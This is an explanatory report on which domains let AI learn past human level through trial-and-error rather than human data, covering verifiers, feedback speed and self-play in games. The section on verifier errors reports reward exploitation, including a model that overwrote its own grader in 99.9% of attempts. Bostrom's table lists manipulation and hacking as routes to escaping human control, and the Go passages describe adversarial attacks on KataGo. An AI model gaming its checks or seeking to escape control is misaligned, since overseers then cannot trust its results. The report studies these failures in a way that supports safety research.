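# Which strategically important domains let AI learn past human level without human data

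## Human data, feedback and the domains in question

A machine-learning system can acquire a skill by copying examples or by trying things out and keeping what works. The large language models behind today's chatbots first learn by copying, as developers train them to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of books, websites and forum posts, nearly all written by people. Human data includes such text, as well as demonstrations, recorded games and ratings. It has greatly improved AI, but it contains only what people have already done, thought or approved of. How far a system can get beyond that varies greatly by field, and depends above all on how quickly, cheaply and reliably it can find out whether an attempt worked.

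### Imitation and its ceiling

The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning. Researchers record what an expert saw and did, then train a model to give the expert's action a high probability for the same observation. The method suits skills that are hard to write down as rules. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for machines that act in the physical world, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Language-model training is also behaviour cloning if the text is viewed as expert demonstrations of human behaviour, as in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026).

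This procedure measures only how far an action is from the expert's, not whether it was good. An imitating agent is therefore not generally meant to outperform its expert, as the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) points out. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the quality of the demonstrations as a ceiling on performance, because a perfect copy of the expert also repeats the expert's errors.

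The ceiling is softer than it sounds. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small networks to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. They cut off the data at a maximum player rating of 1000, 1300 or 1500. In theory such a network should end up no better than its sources. If it imitates *k* equally represented players perfectly, it chooses each move with the average of their probabilities, so its expected score *R* is the average of theirs:

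*R*(network) = [*R*(player 1) + … + *R*(player *k*)] / *k*

An average cannot exceed the largest of its terms.

A network trained to copy human players can outplay them if a setting called temperature is low enough. Temperature controls how strongly the network favours its likeliest move. Near zero, it always plays that move, which amounts to taking a vote among the players it copied. Suppose each player finds the right move 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over a dozen different blunders. A faithful copy would also find the right move 40% of the time, but the vote would select it every time. At a temperature of 0.001, networks trained only on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 both played at about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the games, since voting removes errors only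 if the players make different ones.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same effect with factual knowledge. They invented a web of fictional facts and had 100 simulated experts write about it, each with only a fifth of the facts right. A model that learned from all of them answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. They also describe two other ways a model can outperform the individual experts it learns from. If experts write mostly about what they know, the model learns law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers. It can also combine one expert's fact with another's to answer a question that neither expert could.

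That last route is a gain, and many human discoveries are probably combinations of this sort, but the pieces were already in the data. Human games provide no support for a chess move that no player would consider, and a model that only imitates those games cannot find out that the move wins.

### Trial, error and the part that people play

Reinforcement learning can train a system without anyone knowing the right action in advance, as long as there is a way to score its attempts. The system acts, receives a numerical score (the reward), and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A winning move is therefore reinforced even if experts find it strange. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, likens the method to operant conditioning in psychology. However, a learner that never succeeds has little to learn from. *Physical AI* reports tasks that were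 solved using human demonstrations but not by the reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison.

People can enter this process to very different degrees, and talk of AI "without human data" tends to blur them.

Some systems use no human examples. They start from random behaviour with only a set of rules and a reward, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Strictly speaking, "without human data" fits only these systems, and even here people wrote the rules and chose the goal. David Silver, a leading figure in DeepMind's work on games, now wants to take the approach far beyond games with his company, Ineffable Intelligence. Huang and Lin, who work for Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company plans a system that discovers everything for itself, from motor skills to intellectual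 breakthroughs, with no pre-training on human text. Kahn reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, which shows investors' confidence but is not evidence that the method works outside games.

Systems that train on human text first and learn from outcomes afterwards are far more common, and include most of today's leading language models. Pre-training gives them language, facts and a rough competence at most tasks. Reinforcement learning then improves them on tasks with a result that a program can check, such as whether a piece of software runs. For example, OpenAI trained o3 by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Human text determines such a model's initial abilities and may also bias its search towards approaches that people would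 take, but it does not seem to determine the model's final abilities. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent results of AI a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and no human text contained that proof.

Human opinion can also serve as the reward. Raters compare two answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This is reinforcement learning, but the reward depends on what people think of an answer, not on what the answer would lead to.

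Developers usually combine these methods. A single model may learn to write from human text, to be polite from raters' feedback and to program from running code. It therefore makes more sense to ask where a particular ability came from than to classify whole models. A strict reading of "without human data" would exclude nearly everything the leading companies now build. Systems that start from scratch and those that start from human text are both relevant to whether AI can learn past human level, as long as outcomes drive the later gains.

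### The era of experience

In the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the pioneers of reinforcement learning, argue for learning from outcomes rather than human opinion. They begin by arguing that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that this data cannot contain theorems or technologies nobody has discovered yet. They propose training on data that the system generates by acting, because such data can get harder as the system improves.

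In their essay, Silver and Sutton distinguish rewards based on human prejudgement, in which an expert judges a proposed action, from grounded rewards, which are based on the action's measured results. For example, a tutoring system could be rewarded for a pupil's exam results, and a system that designs materials for the tensile strength of a sample. They write that relying on prejudgement usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling", because the system cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues.

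This claim is right in a narrower form. People often recognise a better answer than any they could have produced, so a system trained on their opinions can outperform them, but it has no dependable way to become a better judge than they are. If a plan looks foolish to them but would have worked, they give it a low score and the system learns to avoid it. The limit therefore depends on how well people in the field can judge a plan before anyone has tried it. The essay contains no experiment that measures this. It relies on the record of games and on a thought experiment about a system that had learned to reason from the people of 5,000 years ago. Such a system might have explained physical events by spirits, and further imitation would not have corrected it, whereas people corrected this error through experiments and observations.

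Grounded reward can come from people. In Silver and Sutton's example, someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty is measuring a consequence of the recipe, so the report counts as grounded even though it is both an opinion and human data. An expert who approves the recipe after only reading it is prejudging the result. Silver and Sutton concede in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience, but people are part of that experience. The role of people as a source of grounded reward matters most for persuasion and politics, where human reactions are themselves the system's goal.

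Silver and Sutton acknowledge two difficulties. The first is that reinforcement learning had its great successes in simulators, with a single, precisely defined reward, and those systems did not carry over to open-ended problems in the world. They predict that systems which act through computers and instruments will now manage this, using rewards that combine signals such as cost, sales or heart rate and are adjusted when users complain. The second difficulty is that real-world testing takes time. A new drug still needs lengthy trials, for example, and they think such delays may naturally slow AI's improvement of itself. Sutton, at least, doubts that simulation can be enough to avoid them. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* outlines the "big world hypothesis" of Sutton and Khurram Javed, who have since founded a company, Oak Lab. The hypothesis holds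 that the world is so much more complex than any simulator that a system must keep correcting its approximations against the world itself.

### Superhuman in what way, and compared with whom

An AI system can outperform people without learning anything they don't know. It may be faster, or run in more copies. Genewein and colleagues mention the translation of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language into another in under two weeks. A good engineer could have written any given page of the result, but no engineer could have matched the pace. A system may also know about more subjects than any one person. Abreu and colleagues point to chatbots that converse equally well about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. A system can acquire this breadth by imitating people, and it needs only more hardware to add speed and volume.

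An AI system can also surpass people by finding better strategies than any they had come up with, as AlphaZero did with ideas in chess and Go that human players then adopted. This is the kind of superiority that calls for feedback from outcomes. Speed can lead to new strategies, because a system that makes a million attempts and keeps the best will sometimes find one. But the system needs a verifier, meaning any procedure that scores an attempt, to identify the best.

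People differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human level" has no well-defined reference point. Genewein and colleagues use two. Their human-level AI roughly equals the median person on most cognitive tasks, while their superintelligence must reliably beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They fix a date because better tools make people more capable, which would keep raising the standard. Without a fixed date, people could even match any AI by building one and letting it do the task.

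"Human level" here means the best that people achieve when organized as they normally are for the work, with their usual tools but without the AI system under comparison. In chess that is the best individual player without a computer, in aircraft design it is a team of engineers with its simulation software, and in war it is a commander with a staff. The median person would be too low a bar for judging a single domain, and a research field of thousands would be too high. A claim that a system is superhuman should state which individuals or groups it beat, since a program may well defeat every individual analyst and still lose to a competent department.

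### Domains that bear on power

A domain is strategically important if an advantage in it helps the holder gain or keep power over others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed abilities that give such an advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the list. Bostrom had in mind an AI that seeks control for itself, but the same abilities would also serve a government or company whose AI had them.

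| Ability | Strategic use | Possible sources of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals against opposition | Wargames, business results, the historical record |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, steering decisions, escaping human control | Measured reactions of people |
| Hacking | Taking hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Whether the break-in succeeds |
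| Technology research | Military force, surveillance, space transport | Proof checkers, physics simulators, laboratories |
| Economic productivity | Money, and what it buys | Software tests, output, sales |
| Improvement of AI itself | Raising the system's own intelligence | Training runs |

AI research differs from the other domains because skill at it can make up for weakness in them. An AI that is strong at AI research but weak at dealing with people might build the social skills it lacks. So if AI research alone had fast feedback, slow feedback in the other domains would matter less.

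Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A program that beats the best team of hackers is superhuman by the standard above but falls well short of Bostrom's. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, objects to the more basic assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligent computer and a person to a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be more accurate. His objection does not remove any item from the list, but it is a reason to treat skill in a domain separately from power in the world, because a system may find the better strategy and still lack the money, machines or legal authority to carry it out.

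## What trial-and-error learning requires of a domain

On any task, a reinforcement learning system makes attempts, receives scores and adjusts, then starts the next round from its adjusted state. How much it can improve in a given field depends on how many rounds the field allows, what resources each attempt takes and how reliable the scores are.

### One round of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the version of the loop behind most openly published reasoning models, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, say eight. The verifier gives each one a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The program then works out how far each solution stands above or below its group:

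advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight solutions pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each fail −0.58. The program raises the probability of every word choice in the passing solutions and lowers it in the failing ones, in proportion to these numbers. Nobody has to know which step made the difference, because over many problems helpful steps occur more often in passes than in fails and so become more likely, while the effects of irrelevant steps roughly cancel out.

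If all eight solutions in a group fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The variance of a pass/fail reward is *p*(1−*p*), where *p* is the chance of success. It peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50% and falls to zero when *p* is 0% or 100%. When *p* is 1%, the variance is about 0.01, and 92% of groups of eight contain no success. Rad and colleagues calculate that a model improves fastest on problems it solves about half the time.

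*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) makes a similar point in terms of information. A pass/fail result carries at most one bit, when the model succeeds half the time, and about 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. If a long task takes a million tokens (word fragments), the model gets at most one bit from all of them, compared with perhaps three bits per token when it learns to predict human text. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a plan worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a careless forum comment. A verifier that gives partial credit can also convey more than one bit.

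Trial-and-error learning needs successes to reinforce, so it helps to start from human data. Imitating human code, for example, raises a model's success rate from practically zero to a level where training has some successes to work with. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *M* attempts is 1 − (1−*p*)^*M*. A thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail if *p* is one in a million, but have a 63% chance of producing at least one success if *p* is one in a thousand. Human data is therefore most useful where trials are scarce. AlphaZero could do without it partly because even a game of Go between two random players has a winner.

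Rad and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that a model that never solves a problem cannot learn to solve it, so reinforcement learning improves the methods a model already has and does not reliably add new ones. This follows from their equations, which treat each problem in isolation. But developers train on many problems at once, and practice on easier ones can raise the success rate on a harder one above zero. A domain with problems at every level of difficulty is therefore easier to learn than one with only the hardest problems.

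### Properties of a trainable task

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has a shorter list, quoted in Simon Willison (2025). He wants an environment that is resettable, efficient (it allows many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score any attempt). The table combines the lists and gives examples of missing properties.

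| Property | Meaning | A case that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth (Wei) | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | A fair constitution |
| Speed (Wei) | Checking takes seconds | A diet meant to prevent disease |
| Parallel checking (Wei) | Many solutions can go through the check at once | A national election |
| Low noise (Wei) | The score closely follows the quality of the solution | A firm's profits in a boom |
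| Graded reward (Wei) | It is easy to rank solutions, beyond right and wrong | A password |
| Resettable (Karpathy) | The learner can start again from the same position | A war |

Karpathy's first condition, that the learner can attempt the same problem again, is not on Wei's list. It is also the condition that politics, business and war most clearly fail to meet. After a failed price war, a company has less money and its rivals know its methods, so its next attempt is at a different problem.

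People can improve some of these properties by preparing the task. Wei gives the examples of answer keys for mathematics problems and tests for code. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is slow, but once someone has written good tests, a computer can check each program in seconds. Preparation helps less with Wei's example of a novel diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

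### Verifier's law as a claim

Wei concludes from these properties that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei calls this "verifier's law".

The second half is hard to refute. If a task stays unsolved, a defender can reply that it was impossible or that AI will solve it later. Wei also makes a more testable prediction, that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within the next few years. A task would count against this prediction if it had all five properties, people knew that a solution existed, and AI still failed after as much training as developers devote to programming.

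Ease of checking alone is not enough. A computer can instantly test a guess at a random 20-character password, but a guess with 19 correct characters is rejected just like a guess with none, so practice does not bring the learner any closer. The password task lacks Wei's fifth property, which is a reason to take the full list more seriously than the slogan. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) connects tasks like this one to the complexity class NP, which contains problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but not necessarily find quickly.

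Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that these were easy to check. But he also notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would have struggled to become popular, which leaves almost none for comparison. Developers' choices about what to train on also make it harder to isolate the effect of easy checking. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach reports Karpathy's remark that models excel at whatever the laboratories include in reinforcement learning and struggle outside it. Programming may have advanced so fast because it is verifiable, lucrative, or both. A fair test would put equal effort into tasks of similar difficulty that differ in how easily a verifier can score them.

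The first half of the law is false as a general statement about training, because models learned to write fluent prose by imitation, without anyone scoring their attempts. It is more plausible for progress beyond the human examples, where copying no longer helps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which used language models to check solutions as well as produce them, offers some support. Checking brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics problems than on tasks such as factual recall, where a model needs much the same knowledge to check an answer as to give it. A verifier helps if it has something the learner lacks, such as a rule, an instrument or an answer key.

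### Time and cost

Let *N* be the total number of trials, *t* the time one trial takes, *k* the number that can run at once and *R* the number of successive rounds. Ignoring the time for computation between rounds,

time ≈ the larger of *Nt*/*k* and *Rt*

cost = *N* × price of one trial

More equipment increases *k*, which reduces the first term but not the second, because each round has to wait for the results of the one before. 1,000 rounds take at least 17 minutes if each result takes one second, 2.7 years if each trial is a one-day experiment, and 4,000 years if each is a four-year election cycle.

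A thousand rounds is a realistic order of magnitude. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), small language models needed up to 500 rounds of 256 attempts each to improve from about 20% to about 90% on a set of decimal sums. Ambitious systems use many more trials. According to *The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, used about 4.9 million games, and AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, used about 80 million formal problems. A million checks in a row would take 12 days at one second each and 114 years at one hour each. Rozanov and colleagues conclude that slow feedback fundamentally limits methods that rely purely on data.

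Those totals assume one check at a time, which is often too pessimistic. With 10,000 machines, five million one-hour trials take about three weeks. The 1,000 rounds still need six weeks, so they become the constraint, and buying more machines no longer helps. Cost may become the constraint well before that. A million trials cost $1,000 at a tenth of a cent each, but $1 billion at $1,000 each.

Better use of each trial can reduce both *N* and *R*. Rozanov and colleagues divided the task of writing fast programs for graphics chips into the stages a human engineer would follow, which are to make the program run, make its results correct, and then make it faster. Each stage narrows the search for the next, and some give feedback sooner than the final speed test. This approach beat the existing methods they compared it with, but feedback on that task takes only minutes, and the approach depends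 on an expert who knows the right stages. A system that can read an error message or a laboratory report may also learn why an attempt failed. The arithmetic is therefore least favorable for a learner that receives only a score, and it does not rule out progress from a few hundred informative experiments.

### Telling a small gain from luck

Many results depend partly on chance. A good argument may meet a stubborn listener, and a weak one may succeed because the listener already agreed. The number of trials needed to compare two versions of a system then depends on how different they are. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard approximation for each version is

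*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1−*p*₁) + *p*₂(1−*p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling a 51% success rate from a 50% one takes about 39,200 trials per version, or 78,400 in all. Telling 60% from 50% takes fewer than 400 per version. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials, so improvements become harder to detect as they get smaller.

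| One trial | 1,000 successive rounds | Telling 51% from 50%, with 1,000 trials at once |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 17 minutes | 78 seconds |
| Quarter-hour conversation | 10 days | 20 hours |
| One-day experiment | 2.7 years | 78 days |
| Four-year election cycle | 4,000 years | 314 years |

The last figure is unrealistic because no country holds 1,000 comparable elections at once. But a company with millions of users could collect the evidence from conversations in a day, so experiments on persuasion are slow only for those without a large audience.

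A learner does not have to meet this standard before every adjustment. It can make many small changes on weak evidence and let the mistakes average out. But if each trial gives only weak evidence, it still needs many trials before the changes add up to a reliable improvement.

In a 2020 report forecasting when AI might reach human level, Ajeya Cotra combined noise and delay into one quantity, the "effective horizon length". As quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, it is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before it is clear with a given confidence whether a small change to the model improves or worsens its performance. Cotra measured it in "subjective seconds", roughly seconds of experience at a human pace. In the comparison above, one-second trials would take about 22 hours of experience, and quarter-hour conversations 2.2 years. In Cotra's formula, training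 computation rises in direct proportion to the horizon, so the conversational skill would require 900 times as much computation, other things being equal.

This computing requirement becomes easier to meet over time. Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error mainly to growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware and algorithmic improvements. It grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra's figures implied. At the faster rate, a 900-fold increase takes less than three years. The horizon assumptions mattered little because the whole calculation spanned twelve orders of magnitude.

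However, effective horizon length measures the experience a system has to process and excludes time spent waiting. A thousand copies can get through 2.2 years of conversation in 20 hours, but adding copies doesn't make an election happen sooner. *Rt* is therefore more relevant for drug trials and elections.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

This section has so far assumed that the verifier is right, even when luck affects the result, but real verifiers make two kinds of error. In a false negative, the verifier rejects a correct solution, for example when a program accepts only "1/2" and the model writes "0.5". In a false positive, it accepts a wrong one, for example when a faulty program passes a test suite that doesn't include any input on which it fails.

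If such errors strike at random, what matters is a number called Youden's index:

*J* = share of correct solutions accepted − share of wrong solutions accepted

Rad and colleagues derive that the model improves if *J* is positive, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If *J* is zero, the model drifts, and if *J* is negative, it gets worse. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.5, so training takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect verifier. One that accepts 60% of correct solutions and 70% of wrong ones has a *J* of −0.1, so training makes the model worse. Their experiments with a small model on Python tasks showed the same reversal at zero.

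Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed some of the test results while training a model on simple programming problems. When they reversed the results for a randomly chosen 20% of groups, the model ended up within about one percentage point of one trained on correct results. At 30% it lost about two points, and at 40% far more. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it, so at a reversal rate of *q* the average signal shrinks to 1 − 2*q* of its proper size but still points the right way as long as *q* is below one half. These results are uncertain enough that the true losses could be larger. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, mentions a model that collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although *J* was still 0.4. Random errors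 usually slow learning, but no error rate is safe in every case.

Errors with a pattern are more dangerous, because the model can learn the pattern. Reward exploitation means scoring well through a flaw in the verifier or simulator instead of by doing the task. It requires no intention to cheat, because the search that finds brilliant moves nobody had considered will also find bugs, and both earn the same reward. If one attempt in 10,000 solves a hard problem and one in 1,000 triggers a flaw, most of the first successes that training reinforces will be false. People can often spot this on tasks they understand, but beyond human level they find it harder to tell a strange but correct solution from a mistake.

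Egashira and colleagues tested this by planting errors in a verifier for their decimal sums. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual, but later. Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. With a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 86% under a correct verifier. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number.

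The difference arose because "Certainly" can precede a proper calculation, whereas the imitation code replaced the calculation. The verifier's initial error rate would not have predicted this. In another test, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at the start. Across their studies, Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that whether the model can find and repeat an error matters more than how common the error is.

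Models do not always exploit a flawed verifier. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared small models trained on a widely used set of programming tasks with about three tests each to others trained on the same tasks with about 105 different tests each. The smaller test sets inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, and roughly half of the solutions they wrongly rewarded contained real bugs. Yet the two groups' scores on new tasks differed by only 0.2 points. The models already produced these wrong solutions before training, and did not produce them more often over 400 rounds. This is reassuring about ordinary gaps in tests, but a stronger model that trains for longer has more opportunity to find a flaw it can exploit on every task.

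A model has the most opportunity to exploit a verifier when it can access it directly. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a small model could overwrite the program that graded its code. The model ended up exploiting this ability in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

Checks against reality can help even if they are impractical to run in every round. Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed verifier with a correct one at regular intervals. Where accuracy had stalled, using the correct verifier every tenth round removed most of the damage. Where accuracy had collapsed, they needed it every second round, and even then the model usually kept the habit that the flawed verifier rewarded alongside proper reasoning. These figures come from a toy problem, but they give an idea of how much real testing a substitute can replace. If the real test is a one-day experiment,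 1,000 rounds would require 100 days of testing with a real test every tenth round, or 500 days with one every second round.

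## Games: exact rules and self-play

A computer can play out a board game in seconds, restart it from any position and tell from the final board who won. These conditions are close to ideal for trial and error, and some of the clearest cases of AI surpassing people without human data come from games. These systems learned by self-play, meaning they played against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Self-play works far better in some kinds of game than in others, for reasons that are also relevant to politics, business and war.

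### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's neural network, which takes a board position and produces a probability *p* for each legal move and a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training starts from random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

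Before each move, the program runs a search. It explores 800 continuations, and at each position on the way it follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *p* × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here *Q* is the average forecast for the positions that the search has reached through the move, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. Random noise in *p* makes the search occasionally try moves that the network rates as hopeless.

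Each move's share of the visits, π, is usually a better guide than the network's first guess, because the search has looked at what follows. Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search keeps finding good positions behind it and spends 600 of its 800 visits there. Training then pushes the network's 5% towards 75%. When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z* (1, 0 or −1), and training pushes the forecast for every position in that game towards it. Both corrections come from reducing

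(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Without *z*, the search would only be refining the network's own forecasts, with nothing to show whether they were right. The updated network then plays both sides of the next games, so the opponent improves in step with the learner.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
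| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 60 wins, 40 losses |

AlphaZero played about 1,360 chess games a second in training, using 5,000 specialised chips. Someone who played one game an hour, day and night, would need 5,000 years to play as many. Its opponents in the matches, Stockfish and Elmo, were programs, but they were champions of their fields, and chess programs had been improving beyond human level since Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. The two sides ran on different hardware, so the exact margins are hard to interpret. AlphaZero also rediscovered the twelve most popular human chess openings during training, so at least this part of what people had learned over centuries could be recovered from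 the rules.

### What the rules supply

The rules of a game are a perfect simulator. AlphaZero could compute exactly what any move would lead to, both in its games and inside its search, and its skill carried over fully from training to real matches. The rules also determined the result of each game with certainty, so the verifier, in the terms of the previous section, made no errors, and any win counted as valid even if it came from a trick.

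Self-play also provides a curriculum automatically. A program that plays a copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, whatever its level, whereas a beginner playing grandmasters would lose every game. This keeps the program close to the success rate at which it learns fastest.

People still contributed some knowledge. Silver and colleagues matched the network to the grid of the board, encoded rules such as castling, and adjusted the noise for the typical number of legal moves. None of this included information about which moves were good. The program's predecessor, AlphaGo, by contrast, first learned from databases of human games, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts.

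### Why two-player zero-sum games are special

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's average score when the players use strategies *x* and *y*. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, holds that every finite game of this kind has a value *V* and a strategy *x*\* with

*u*(*x*\*, *y*) ≥ *V* for every strategy *y*

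The second player has a strategy that keeps the first player's score to at most *V*. The two players' strategies form an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If the game treats both sides alike, or the players swap sides, *V* averages out to zero, and a player who follows the equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average to any opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each option at random a third of the time. On average, it wins a third of the rounds, draws a third and loses a third, whether the opponent is a world champion or someone who always plays rock. A player who knew that the opponent always plays rock could win every round, so knowledge of people can still increase wins. But a learner that has found the equilibrium does not need that knowledge to avoid losing on average.

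This is why a copy of the learner can replace every human opponent. The simplest form of self-play may cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the learner may switch to paper, then its copy to scissors, and so on. Idealised versions, such as training against the average of all past strategies, provably reach an equilibrium.

The theorem also covers games with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play Generals.io, an online strategy game with several thousand active players. Each side expands an army across a grid, sees only its own territory and the squares next to it, and wins by capturing the enemy's base, called the general.

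An earlier program, described in Straka and Schmid's *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), did learn from human replays before adding self-play. According to Straka's account of the project, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, imitating 16,320 human games took the program to about the top 150 on the public one-against-one ladder. Self-play took it to the top 100, but good defenders could beat its overly aggressive style. It reached the top 25 after the developers added a pool of varied opponents and rewards for land and army size.

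The 2026 program started from random play, trained on no human games and received a reward only for winning or losing. According to Straka, it trained for 260 billion timesteps, over a thousand times as many as the first program, or thousands of years of play at the game's normal pace. A much faster simulator allowed this training to finish in a week on four graphics processors. The program ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It has since fallen to second on the ladder as other people built on the published code.

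Straka and colleagues used human games only to check their simulator, replaying 10,000 of the ladder's ranked games to confirm that it matched the real game. To help the program start learning, they placed the generals two to six steps apart in early games, because a random player almost never captures a general 17 or more steps away. The distance grew as the program improved.

They also tested whether rewards for land and army size would still help. After one day of training, programs with these rewards were strong enough to win about 70% of games against programs without them. After two days that figure had fallen to about 63%, and the researchers expect longer training to narrow the gap further. In this game, at least, human knowledge seems to have been mainly a substitute for computing power.

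### Weaknesses that self-play leaves behind

Real programs only approximate an equilibrium, and the gap can be large. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns much as AlphaZero does. They trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker's training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

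The attacker loses to amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and not defend it until too late. Human experts have learned this strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other programs with the same weakness.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this weakness. KataGo's developer had already added such positions to its training, but new attackers won 91% of games against the December 2023 network, using a different trick, and 56% against the May 2024 network. The researchers then trained a KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defence. It learned to beat each attacker it had met, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation, won 81% of games against it. A different type of neural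 network had the weakness too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

A rival who gets hold of a copy of a military or hacking system could search it for weaknesses in the same way. Superhuman performance against the usual opponents is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe against an enemy who has had time to prepare.

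*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) distinguishes the two kinds of skill. A "champion" wins from the normal starting position, steering towards familiar situations if necessary, while an "expert" finds the best move in any legal position. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, a children's game in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap and win by taking the last counter.

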